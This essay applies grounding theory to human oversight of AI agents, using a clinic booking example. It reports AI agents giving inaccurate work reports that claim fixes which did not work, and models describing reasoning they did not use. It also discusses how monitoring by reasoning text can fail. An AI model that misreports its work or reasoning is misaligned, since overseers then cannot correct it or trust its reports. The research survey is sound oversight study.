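# Whether AI explanations give human overseers a real shared understanding

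## What it would mean for an overseer to share an AI's reasoning

Organisations increasingly hand work to AI systems and keep a person in charge of the result. This overseer must judge, approve or correct the system's work. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis is an overseer, and so is a programmer who reviews code from an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files and running commands. Overseers seldom watch those steps. They mostly read what the system has written about them, then approve or reject the work on that basis.

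After reading an AI's explanation, an overseer may share the system's reasoning or may only believe so. Psychologists and linguists have studied for decades how people deal with the same uncertainty about each other. They call the process grounding, in which conversation partners jointly establish that they have understood what one of them said. Their common ground is whatever both then know or accept, and take each other to know or accept.

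### A change to a clinic's booking program

Suppose the manager of a small clinic wants to fill cancelled appointments. The booking program keeps a cancelled slot blocked until a receptionist frees it by hand, so the manager asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent reads the program, edits two files, runs some tests and sends her a message. The program now offers a cancelled slot by text to the first patient on the waiting list. If the cancellation comes less than 24 hours before the appointment, the program sends the slot to reception instead, because a patient may not see a text in time. The manager, who does not read code, reads the message, finds it sensible and clicks "approve".

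The click would look the same whether she had understood all of the message, half of it or none. Suppose she takes "24 hours" to mean one working day. A patient with an appointment at 3 p.m. on Monday cancels at noon on Sunday. That is 27 hours' notice, so the program texts the waiting list. But the manager has told reception to fill weekend cancellations themselves, and on Monday morning a receptionist phones a second patient to offer the same slot.

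### What the overseer has to go on

An agent like the clinic's can produce several kinds of text about its work. Before it answers, the underlying language model works through the task step by step in reasoning text, also called its chain of thought. In the clinic case, this text might run to pages and include ideas that the agent dropped, such as a 48-hour limit. The company that runs the model may release only a summary of this text. The agent then writes an account after the fact, which is the message the manager read. If she writes back to ask about weekends, the agent writes an answer.

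Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank what an observer might see by its distance from the model's computation: the internal activity itself, the raw reasoning text, a processed version of that text, and the explanation on the user's screen. A summary can drop the hedging and backtracking that would have shown a reader how sure the model was, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The on-screen explanation may be written more for clarity or persuasion than for fidelity. Their experiments cover only the internal activity and the raw text, so they argue for these later losses but did not measure them. Providers also differ in what they release. According to vendor documents that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed in May 2026, OpenAI showed customers summaries of its models' reasoning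 and never the raw text, while Anthropic offered several display modes and, for some models, omitted the reasoning by default.

Overseers rely on an AI's written reasoning because the alternatives are worse. The numbers inside a model mean nothing to a clinic manager, and the log of an agent's actions is long. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes reasoning in human language as an opportunity for safety, since a monitor can search it for signs of intent to misbehave, but warns that the opportunity may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the monitor is often itself an AI model. A human overseer is more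 likely to read the reasoning afterwards.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that research on trust in automation assumed a display that somebody had designed, whereas an agent's summary comes from the same process whose behaviour it describes. Across 5,851 real coding sessions, they found that the agent's final message referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is necessary, since a summary that listed every file the agent opened would be useless. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested reports more directly by writing questions about the state of the work, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. A reader who had only the agent's reports got 52.0% right, while the agent itself got 93.6%. On questions that two AI models had both judged relevant to a supervisor, there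 was still a gap of about 36 points between the reports and the full record. The reader was also a language model, so the test measures what the reports contain, but not what a busy person would take from them.

The manager received a one-shot explanation, which comes once and doesn't let the reader ask questions. An interactive explanation would have let her ask about weekends and get a reply fitted to her question. The figures from Xu and colleagues suggest how much an agent could add if asked, but the manager has to know that there is something to ask. If she is sure that 24 hours means a working day, she has no reason to bring up Sundays.

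A one-shot explainer also has to guess what the reader wants to know. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, concludes that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than a specific alternative. In its message to the manager, the agent explains why late cancellations go to reception rather than to the waiting list. If she was wondering why the limit is 24 hours rather than 48, the message hardly helps her. Miller also describes explanation as social, because explainers adapt their explanations to what they think the listener believes. The clinic's agent had only one short request from which to infer what the manager believed.

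### Four questions about one approval

Whether the manager shares the agent's reasoning depends on four conditions: the explanation is faithful to that reasoning, she understands the explanation, each party knows how much the other has understood, and her confidence matches the facts. In the clinic case, any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the AI's output. Suppose the booking program already sent every patient a reminder 24 hours before an appointment, and the agent copied that number as its limit and added the remark about unread texts afterwards. The manager understands the remark, and the agent confirms her restatement of it. She is certain of the rule but has no firm view on whether the agent arrived at it that way. The only fault is that the explanation misreports where the limit came from. An investigator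 could expose this by changing the reminder to 72 hours and giving the agent the same task afresh. If the limit moved to 72 hours and the stated reason stayed the same, the limit had come from the reminder setting.

An agent's report can also be wrong about what its work achieved. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a real session that resembles the clinic's. A user reported missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The agent had really added the code, but the tables still did not exist because the code discarded every command it was supposed to run. Of 435 work reports that Yang and colleagues checked against the agents' own records, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

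Other studies found fewer problems. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 proposed code changes and flagged only 1.7% for a description that clearly mismatched the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found such descriptions generally consistent with the edits. These results are compatible with the less favorable ones because Gong and colleagues scored whole descriptions on rough signals, such as whether a change that mentions tests touches any test files. Their score missed nearly half of the mismatches that human annotators found in a validation sample, and it would usually miss one false sentence in an otherwise accurate report. An overseer can therefore expect an agent's account to match the work in outline, but should still expect a fair share of accounts to contain a claim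 that the records do not support.

Uptake is how far the overseer has understood the explanation. It can fail harmlessly when both the overseer and the agent know it has failed. Suppose the agent's explanation is faithful, but the manager cannot follow the part about the waiting list and writes back to say so. The agent then treats that part as unresolved, and the manager knows she hasn't understood it.

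A reader can have everything needed for a judgment and still judge badly. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's analysis of its security, that model's answer and the correct reference answer, and asked whether the analysis was right. For one of the models studied, the jury's verdicts matched human labels in 42% of cases, while always voting "correct" would have matched 53%. This is only weak evidence about people, since the jurors were machines and two human experts with the same materials agreed with each other moderately well.

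It is not obvious that an AI agent knows anything about the manager. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, doubt that mutual knowledge is a sensible aim between people and language models. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, offer a way to avoid this problem by using "understands" to refer only to the representations an agent keeps and the actions it takes. On that reading, the question is whether the agent's later behaviour depends on what the manager has actually understood.

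If the agent receives only a click, it has no evidence that the manager understood its explanation, even if the explanation was faithful and she understood it perfectly, with as much confidence as was warranted. When she later asks for "the same rule" in the physiotherapy bookings, the agent has to guess which rule she means. Human colleagues face this problem too. Lindley and colleagues interviewed a machine-learning research team whose members described believing that they were all pursuing the same objective, while each interpreted its priorities or success criteria a little differently. In a scientific team they also studied, three people gave three different answers to a single question from an agent. These are small qualitative studies, but they show how such differences can go unnoticed until people have to state their answers.

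An overseer can misjudge how well she understands a system even when the explanation she received was faithful and she understood it correctly. The manager has restated the 24-hour rule correctly and the agent has confirmed it, so she feels that she understands the booking program. But nobody told her what happens when a patient on the waiting list ignores the text, and if someone asked, she would answer immediately and get it wrong. She has an illusion of understanding, which means believing that one understands something better than a test shows. A manager who understands the rule but doubts herself makes the reverse error, and may delay a good change for a week. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, warn that reasoning text may give people a false sense of transparency. They argue this without measuring it in readers, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich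 cite user studies in which an interface built to help people find an agent's errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

Three of these failures occur together in the Sunday cancellation: the manager misread the explanation, she felt sure of her reading, and the agent had no way to detect the mistake. The explanation may still have been perfectly faithful, and in that case a test of faithfulness alone would have passed the exchange. Li and colleagues make a similar point about AI monitors, that evidence for one property of an oversight arrangement does not establish another. In one of their experiments, a monitor correctly distinguished answers that a misleading hint had changed from answers it had not. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success did not show that the reasoning text was faithful or that reading it had helped.

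### The argument, the process and agreement

"Understanding the AI's reasoning" can mean understanding an argument for the answer or understanding the process that produced it. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which the two differ. Researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. It combined something like a lookup table, for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with features that did addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That description is a correct argument for 95 that a reader could easily follow and check, but it would give them the wrong idea of how the model adds.

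For some decisions, the argument is enough. A reader can check a proof without knowing how the mathematician found it, and the manager can judge the point about unread texts on its merits. How the agent reached its answer matters when she has to predict what it will do next. For example, she might send it to a sister clinic where reminders go out 72 hours ahead. She should expect another 24-hour limit if the agent reasons from unread texts, but a 72-hour limit if it copies the reminder setting. The process also matters somewhat for the single approval, because an agent that copied a number probably never considered the case for a different one.

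Barez and colleagues set four conditions for reasoning text to count as a faithful account of the process. Each step must be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some unstated factor. The account must be complete, disclosing all the critical causes, though it need not list every internal computation. And the reasoning must be sound. The remark about unread texts is sound but, if the agent really copied the setting, fails the other three conditions. Soundness fits awkwardly on this list, because an agent that reasoned badly and reported its reasoning exactly would fail the condition, even though an overseer would want that report. Barez and colleagues call soundness "not a strict requirement", since a model can reason incorrectly, but then count all four conditions as jointly necessary.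 The simpler definition, that an explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, avoids this problem.

Researchers can easily lose this distinction. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that use reasoning text and estimate that 21.7% base a central claim on the assumption that this text accurately describes the model's computation. Of 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did this.

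Agreement is also separate from understanding. The manager may understand the rule and the reason for it and still want 48 hours. She may also approve a rule without understanding it because the message sounded competent, but that kind of agreement doesn't protect the clinic. Lindley and colleagues similarly argue that team members may disagree, provided they understand their differences well enough to coordinate. An overseer who rejects a change for a relevant reason has probably understood more than one who clicks "approve".

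### Three uses of the word "grounding"

AI researchers use "grounding" in two other senses that have little to do with mutual understanding. The first is linking words to the real-world things they refer to. *Towards Harnessing Large Language Models for Comprehension of Conversational Grounding* (2024) distinguishes conversational grounding from visual grounding, which makes this kind of link, and *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) notes the related complaint that language models' text is not grounded in any model of the world. In the second sense, often used by people who build search and question-answering systems, an answer is grounded when the documents it draws on support it.

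Conversational grounding concerns whether the two parties understand each other. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) holds that a contribution enters common ground only after the partners have given sufficient evidence of mutual understanding and acceptance. How much evidence is sufficient depends on the task, and a manager approving a booking rule can accept less than a doctor approving a change to a dose calculation. The manager would still have read 24 hours as a working day even if the clinic agent's message had passed both of the other tests, with "slot" tied to the right database entries and every sentence backed by a line of code.

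## The theory of how conversation partners reach mutual understanding

The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues developed grounding theory in the 1980s and 1990s and tested much of it against recordings of everyday British conversations. Clark and Schaefer's *Contributing to Discourse* (1989) argues that adding something to a conversation takes more than uttering the right sentence at the right moment, because listeners get distracted, mishear words and mistake what they refer to. The speaker and the listener then form different beliefs about what they share, and later misunderstandings build on the first. Most theorists of language at the time assumed that uttering the right sentence was enough. On that assumption, the clinic manager and the agent would have shared the rule about cancelled slots as soon as the message reached her screen.

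### Knowing that the other person knows

Two people can know the same thing without having it as common ground. Clark and Marshall (1981) show this with an example in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is on at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later picks up the paper and sees both the correction and the circle. Both of them now know which film is on, and Ann knows that Bob knows, but Bob doesn't know that Ann does. If she asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*.

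Clark and Marshall then build further versions, each of which meets the condition that the last one failed and fails the next. Writing *p* for the fact about the film, Ann seems to need all of these:

1. Ann knows that *p*.
2. Ann knows that Bob knows that *p*.
3. Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that *p*.
4. Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows that *p*, and so on without end.

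Checking an endless list of conditions would take forever, yet people refer to films and candles in a second or two. One possible explanation is that people check only the first few conditions, since the rest nearly always hold if the fourth does. Clark and Marshall accept that people may sometimes do this but doubt that they normally do. Anything more complex than the fourth condition, they write, can be "obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". They also cite a study in which fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could describe relations like the third condition, although much younger children refer to things competently most of the time.

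Their preferred answer is that people look for a single event that supports the whole list at once. Suppose Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each can see the other looking at it. Ann could derive any of the conditions from that scene, so she doesn't have to check them one by one. Clark (1996), in the *Common ground* chapter of *Using Language*, calls such an event a shared basis and builds the definition of common ground on it, following the philosopher David Lewis. A proposition *p* is common ground for two people if there is some basis *b* such that:

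1. both have information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to both that they both have this information;
3. *b* indicates to both that *p*.

The weaker the evidence for mutual understanding, the more the two people have to assume. If the candle is in front of them, Ann need only assume that Bob is rational and is attending to it at the same time as she is. If it has only come up in conversation, she must also assume that Bob understood her words, and if that conversation was yesterday, she must assume that he remembers it.

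The agent's message to the manager is a basis of this weaker sort. Even if the agent can tell that she opened it, which satisfies the first two conditions, the third fails because the message indicates a limit of one working day to the manager and 24 clock hours to the agent. Her mistake has a fairly ordinary cause. People treat as common ground whatever they think everyone in their community knows, and someone who has worked with the same receptionists for years may assume that notice periods skip the weekend, but an agent that has read two program files doesn't belong to that community.

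Clark points out that only an omniscient observer could say what two people's common ground really is. The two people act on their own beliefs about it, and these can conflict without either of them noticing. He imagines looking at a shell on the beach with his son. Clark assumes they both think it is a snail shell, while his son assumes they both think it is a conch. They discover the mismatch only when Clark later asks his son what he thought of the snail shell.

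### Presentation and acceptance

Because a sentence can fail in many ways, Clark and Schaefer treat a contribution to a conversation as something two people do together. In the presentation phase, A presents an utterance for B to consider, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence, A can believe that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that he believes he understands, assuming that A will then believe it too. A's contribution is complete when both phases are complete.

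The grounding criterion determines how much evidence of understanding is enough. Both partners must believe that one has understood what the other meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes Don, who emails a colleague to suggest lunch. If Don hates being stood up, he will want a clear reply before he counts the lunch as arranged, but he can accept less evidence if he plans to be at the restaurant bar anyway. Two partners may also set different criteria. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, imagine a father who teaches his five-year-old a game and keeps testing the boy long after the boy thinks he has understood.

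For any part of what A presents, B can be in one of four states. He may have failed to notice it (state 0), noticed it without hearing it correctly (state 1), heard it correctly without understanding it (state 2), or understood what A meant (state 3). The manager was in state 2 for the words "24 hours" but believed she was in state 3.

Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence that B can give, roughly from weakest to strongest. The examples from the clinic show what each might look like for an overseer:

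1. **Continued attention.** B goes on looking and listening. The manager keeps the message open.
2. **A relevant next contribution.** B moves on to whatever ought to come next. The manager asks for the same rule in the physiotherapy bookings.
3. **Acknowledgement.** B nods or says "uh huh". The manager types "looks good".
4. **Demonstration.** B shows what he took A to mean, for instance in a paraphrase. The manager writes that a Sunday cancellation for Monday will go to reception.
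5. **Display.** B repeats A's words verbatim. The manager types "24 hours".

Repetition, at the top of this ranking, suits some content better than others. It works well for a telephone number, where only the digits have to be right. Clark and Brennan describe British directory enquiries in which callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. But a manager who repeats "24 hours" shows only that she has read the words, while her paraphrase about Sunday would expose the mistake. Demonstration is therefore better evidence that someone has understood an explanation.

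A relevant next contribution can also be stronger evidence of understanding than its low rank suggests. In one recorded conversation, a man asks how much Norman "gets off", and another man answers "only Friday and Monday". The answer shows that he took the question to be about days of leave. An answer of six hundred pounds a month would have revealed a misunderstanding immediately. The manager's request for "the same rule" fits either reading of the rule, so it doesn't show which one the manager has in mind.

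Clark and Schaefer argue that although a partner could fail to understand any acceptance, acceptances don't go on forever, because each step needs weaker evidence than the one before. For example, when a caller reads out a library number, the other person repeats it, the caller says "yes", and the other person says thanks and moves on. Traum, who works on computer models of dialogue, offers the simpler hypothesis that an utterance needs no acknowledgement to the extent that it only responds to an earlier one. On either account, an exchange can properly end with "looks good", without a further reply from the agent.

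Acceptance is provisional, however. One speaker in the recordings asks who evaluates a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. He replies that he meant who decides the price it will go on the market at. He could correct the misunderstanding only because the answer had revealed it. This is partly why Clark and Brennan insist that people look for positive evidence of understanding, not just signs of trouble. Someone who relied on the absence of complaints would often accept things with little justification. An approval screen that treats a click as understanding also relies on the absence of complaints.

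Clark and Brennan adopt from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners try to minimise the total work they both do from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Offering a rough version and letting the listener help often takes less work than composing a perfect one. In an experiment with abstract figures, one speaker described a figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a questioning tone. More planning might not have helped, because the speaker didn't know whether the partner would recognise the figure from that description. For similar reasons, people break difficult material into instalments and wait for a sign of understanding after each one.

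### The clinic message, turn by turn

In the one-shot version of the clinic case, the agent's message is the presentation. The manager reads it and clicks "approve". In the model's terms, the click is at best a relevant next step, and it is compatible with every state from 0 to 3, since she could click without reading the message. The click lets the agent go ahead, but the exchange ends when the acceptance phase has barely begun, and the agent has no further turn to check how she understood the message.

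Suppose the screen has a comment box and she types "looks good". That is an acknowledgement, so it counts for more than a click. Clark and Schaefer analyse a similar case, in which a listener says "oh" after hearing a question for the second time. The "oh" makes it mutually known that he *thinks* he has understood, which still falls short of the grounding criterion. Similarly, "looks good" establishes only that the manager believes she has understood the rule well enough and approves of it as she understands it. It doesn't show how she understands it. If the agent then treats 24 hours by the clock as common ground, it relies on something for which she gave no evidence.

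Her phrase also combines understanding and approval. In the model, accepting an utterance means only accepting it as understood, but "looks good" can mean both, so an agent can't tell whether she checked that she understood before she approved.

Suppose the same message arrives in a chat. The manager answers that she is glad a Sunday cancellation for Monday afternoon will go to reception. She means this as a passing remark, but it demonstrates what she has understood, and she has it wrong. The agent replies that a patient who cancels at noon on Sunday still gives more than 24 hours' notice, so the program would text the waiting list. The manager then explains how reception handles weekends.

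The manager has now presented something, and the agent has to give evidence of understanding it. "Understood" would be just as weak as her "looks good" was. A better reply restates the change so that she can catch a mistake. The agent says that any cancellation arriving between closing time on Friday and opening time on Monday will go to reception, however much notice the patient gives, and she says yes. When she later asks for "the same rule" in the physiotherapy bookings, both of them can identify the rule she means.

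Five short messages prevented Monday's mix-up, but only because the manager happened to choose an example where the two readings gave different results. If she had instead said that a cancellation made on Tuesday morning for Wednesday afternoon would go to the waiting list, she would have been right on either reading. The agent would have had nothing to correct, and the chat would have ended with the same misunderstanding as the click.

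### What the medium makes cheap or expensive

Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect how people ground. Face-to-face conversation has the first six, while letters and email have only the last two. They deliberately leave out one-way media such as books and newspapers, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs treat novels and lectures as secondary to conversation. A one-shot explanation is therefore a borderline case for the theory, similar to a letter that the reader cannot answer. The table applies the eight properties to a one-shot explanation, a typed chat, and a shared workspace where the manager and the agent can both see and change a test copy of the booking calendar.

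| Property | One-shot explanation | Typed chat | Shared workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: both share the same surroundings | No | No | In part: the same calendar |
| Visibility: each can see the other | No | No | No, only the other's actions |
| Audibility: they communicate by speaking | No | No | Only with a voice channel |
| Cotemporality: one receives roughly as the other produces | No | Yes, if both are active | Yes |
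| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | Only one turn | Yes | In part: edits can interleave |
| Reviewability: one can go back over messages | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a history |
| Revisability: one can revise before the other sees | Yes | Yes | In part: some edits show at once |

When a medium lacks a property, some ways of grounding become harder. Clark and Brennan distinguish eleven kinds of difficulty, which they call costs. The speaker bears the costs of formulating and producing a message, and the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it. Both bear the other seven, which are starting an exchange, delaying a turn, being unable to time replies precisely (asynchrony), changing speakers, pointing at or showing things (display), making mistakes, and repairing them.

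An AI agent upsets the usual balance between these burdens because it can formulate and produce text with almost no effort. A person writing a letter keeps it short partly to save work, but the agent has no such reason. When it sends a single long explanation, it shifts the work to the manager, who has to read and understand it. Changing speakers takes her no effort because she never gets a turn, and an hour's delay before she reads the message does no harm. Faults are a serious problem, though, because they remain until someone notices their effects, and repairing them requires a new exchange.

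A chat makes it much easier to change speakers and repair misunderstandings, but both still take effort. The manager has to formulate a question and type it, while approving takes one click. She also can't signal halfway through a paragraph whether she is following, so the agent may build three more sentences on a point that she has already misread. Pointing something out remains awkward too, because she has to describe in words which appointment she means.

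The workspace makes it easiest to show things. She can place a test patient at 3 p.m. on Monday, cancel the appointment as of noon on Sunday and watch where the slot goes. But it takes more work to set up, and she has to learn to read the display. Brennan argues that screens with movable objects became popular because they support grounding. They keep the relevant objects in view, let people act in small reversible steps and show the result of each step immediately. In her contrasting example, Don copies two files into what he believes is a folder called "public". No such folder exists, so the computer creates a file with that name and then overwrites it with the second one, returning only a bare prompt each time. Don has to look for evidence that the computer could have given him, and Brennan observes that this extra work often falls to the user. In their review of experiments with human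 pairs, Poelitz and colleagues also note that seeing the work area often helps common ground more than seeing the partner's face.

### What the theory predicts for AI explanation

Grounding theory implies that an overseer who can question an explanation will tend to understand it better than one who can only read it. If the agent has guessed the reader's beliefs correctly, though, a one-shot explanation should work about as well as a conversation. The benefit of interaction should be largest when the agent couldn't have known what the reader took for granted, as with the manager's working day. An experiment that averages over many easy cases might therefore find little benefit even if the theory is right.

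How the overseer replies should also matter more than whether she can reply. A manager who answers each instalment with "ok" gives the agent hardly any more evidence of her understanding than a silent reader does. She should do only slightly better than that reader, and clearly worse than a manager who restates the rule or tries it on a case.

How much effort an overseer puts into understanding an explanation will depend on what she thinks the task requires. If approval feels like a formality, the principle of least collaborative effort implies that she will do just enough to get through it. She may also check some parts of the message more strictly than others. Poelitz and colleagues describe a study in which pairs worked on the layout of a bank. The researchers suggested that partners wanted explicit acceptance of each solution but let the arguments for it pass unless somebody objected.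 An overseer who behaves like this will confirm what the agent is going to do without confirming that she understands its reasons, which she needs to predict its next decision. A better-written explanation would be unlikely to fix this, since she isn't having trouble with the wording.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe a speaker as choosing her words based on the common ground she has built up with her partner. If an agent does something similar, the theory also predicts that a deputy who reads the transcript of the manager's chat will understand less of it than the manager did, even though the words are the same. Experiments with people who overhear a conversation test this idea directly.

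### Starting from one's own point of view

Other psychologists doubt that people take much account of common ground at first. They think speakers and listeners start from their own perspective, because that takes less effort, and adjust to their partner later if something prompts them to. Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025), in *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, use a version of this view in which people both rely on their own perspective and adapt to their partner. They distinguish core common ground, which people presume before they start talking, from emergent common ground, which they build as they talk. When people presume too much core common ground, they see no need to adapt what they say to the listener.

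Both sides expect feedback to help. Clark and Marshall allow that speakers sometimes guess what a listener knows and repair the reference when the listener looks puzzled. The two sides disagree about what happens before any feedback arrives. If people consult common ground from the start, a manager who remembers that the agent knows nothing about the clinic's weekends should read "24 hours" with that in mind. If people start from their own perspective, as the egocentric view holds, she will read it as a working day despite knowing this, and more often when she is in a hurry. The egocentric view is therefore more pessimistic about one-shot explanations, because it predicts that readers will err towards what they already believe and, since that reading feels natural, will have little reason to ask a question.

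The two views are difficult to tell apart by experiment. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that many experiments support a simpler theory, because they do not separate common information from information that a person merely has. To show an effect of common ground, researchers must keep the information the same and vary only whether it is common. In the clinic, they could compare two managers who both know that reception fills weekend slots by hand, but only one of whom has told the agent. If only the manager who told the agent expects its "24 hours" to allow for weekends, she is using common ground. If both expect it, they are interpreting the message using just their own knowledge.

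Dombi and colleagues had 32 Hungarian speakers talk to a chatbot in English on three consecutive days, for 96 conversations in total. People tended to approach the chatbot as if it were human, then changed how they opened and closed conversations, how direct they were and how they repaired misunderstandings. This fits the idea that people start egocentrically and then adjust. But the participants were also learning what a chatbot can do, so their own information changed along with whatever they shared with the chatbot. The study doesn't meet the stricter test, and open-ended conversation in a foreign language is quite different from approving an agent's work. Still, it suggests that a person's first few exchanges with an AI system may be a poor guide to later ones.

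Both views imply that an overseer like the manager needs feedback that could prove her wrong. On the egocentric view, she also shouldn't be the only one responsible for asking for it.

### Whether an AI can be a party to common ground

The theory assumes that each partner can hold beliefs about the other. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, think that large language models can fill enough of this role to be useful. Most interpretability research, which tries to understand how AI models work, treats the model as an object to inspect. In what the paper calls agentic interpretability, the model acts more like a teacher. It volunteers help over many turns, learning what the user knows and using this to help the user understand the model better.

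The model's picture of the user can be as simple as remembering that she said she didn't know about gravitational waves, or as elaborate as a structured record of what she has understood and where she is confused. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a picture, a model has to rely on luck or verbosity to explain anything complex. The clinic agent had no such picture when it wrote its one-shot message. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess model that works out which kinds of sacrifice a player already understands and then sets puzzles just beyond that level. Their examples are hypothetical, so they give reasons to build such systems but don't show that the systems work.

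Co-constructive accounts of explanation share the central idea. In these accounts, the explainer and the listener produce an explanation together, through what the listener asks, restates or gets wrong. On this view, the explanation was the whole exchange about Sundays, and the agent's original message only began it. The listener's responses are part of the explanation, just as acceptance is part of a contribution in Clark and Schaefer's model.

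Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that if the user's questions are part of the explanation, the result depends on the path the conversation takes. A manager who mentions Sundays will come away with a different account from one who asks about text reminders, and researchers will struggle to reproduce either conversation or isolate what made it work. Kim and colleagues raise much the same problem, and suggest that the model could write a summary at the end, like meeting notes, that people could check and share.

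The variation between explanations is a problem for anyone who wants to compare systems or audit a decision afterwards. It is much less of a problem for the manager, because an explanation that addresses her misunderstanding should differ from one that addresses somebody else's. The summary only partly solves the auditor's problem. The manager can use it to check what she took away from the conversation, but for anyone who missed that conversation it is another one-shot explanation.

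The other, more basic objection, raised by Poelitz and colleagues, is that a language model can imitate grounding by repeating the user's words or sticking to the same terms, without any shared plan or goal behind them. When the agent writes that weekend cancellations will go to reception, it may have changed the program or merely rephrased the manager's sentence. People also nod without understanding, but Clark and Marshall's method for stopping the regress assumes that the partner is attending and would draw the same conclusions from the same scene. That is usually a safe assumption about an adult across the table, whereas the manager would need to find out whether it holds for an AI agent. If the agent begins a new session without the old conversation, it may not even be able to recall what they settled.

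### Whether working coordination is enough

A natural response is to ask whether the two parties work together successfully rather than what the agent believes, since people can't inspect each other's beliefs directly either. Poelitz and colleagues take this approach in their benchmark, where the evidence of grounding is that a person and an AI system coordinate their actions in a shared task. The approach fits Lindley and colleagues' proposed reading of "understands", which refers only to what an agent records and does. It also fits the grounding criterion, which has always depended on the partners' current purposes.

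Coordination can succeed by accident. Clark describes a father and son who both believe they have a mutual understanding that the father will be home at six. Each bases this belief on a note he left for the other, but the son never read his father's note and the father never got his son's. Everything goes smoothly at six, yet neither was justified in thinking they had an understanding. If the father's plans changed, he would not know what his son was expecting.

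The clinic manager and the program could similarly agree for months, because one working day and 24 hours by the clock usually give the same answer for appointments from Tuesday to Friday. The two differ only when a patient cancels a Monday appointment over the weekend, or when a public holiday falls midweek. A run of successful bookings is weak evidence that she has understood the rule unless it includes cases like these.

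An agent can also coordinate well by adapting on its own. If it notices that the manager dislikes weekend texts and silently stops sending them, the bookings will go well, but she will understand the program no better than before. That might be fine for an assistant, but an overseer has to notice when the agent is wrong, which is harder if the agent works around her misunderstandings.

So coordination is a reasonable test of common ground with an AI system, provided that it covers cases where a misunderstanding would lead to a different action and that some of the success depends on the overseer's own judgment. Such a test doesn't require settling whether the agent has beliefs. Kim and colleagues take a similar position, accepting that nobody can directly evaluate the two parties' pictures of each other. They propose to test, among other things, whether people can predict what the model will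 do with new inputs.

### Successful grounding on a false account

Grounding can establish that the manager has understood what the agent meant, but not that what the agent meant is true. In the earlier case, the agent copied its limit from the reminder setting. The manager restates the reason about unread texts, the agent confirms it, and she applies it correctly to an example. They have met a demanding grounding criterion, but both now wrongly treat it as settled that the limit exists because patients may not see a text in time.

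Lies between people can have the same result. Clark imagines luring his son to a surprise party by telling him that the neighbours have a new dog. The son then thinks they both believe there is a dog. The father has more to keep track of, because he knows both what his son believes and that there is no dog. A clever enough question might expose the lie, because the father could let the truth slip.

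The clinic's agent may have no such second record. Kim and colleagues write, "Models do not know why they behave as they do." If the agent has no access to how it arrived at the limit, more questions will produce only elaborations of the reason it gave. Zhu and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale need not reflect the computation behind the output. Experiments on faithfulness are needed to determine how often that happens, but the theory already shows why conversation alone won't solve the problem. Each successful turn adds evidence that the manager has understood the account, but not that the account is right.

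A good conversation can even leave her worse off in this respect. If she had only clicked "approve", she might have had no view about where the limit came from. But because she discussed the reason and saw the agent confirm it, she will probably use that reason to predict the agent's limit at the sister clinic, where the reminder setting is different, and she will get it wrong.

Finding the error requires evidence from outside the conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal workings, and compare its explanations with the effects they observe. They still consider direct inspection of the model a better fit for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be trying to deceive its questioner. The manager can't alter or inspect the model's internal workings, but she could ask someone to change the reminder setting and run the task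 again.

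## Experiments with pairs of people

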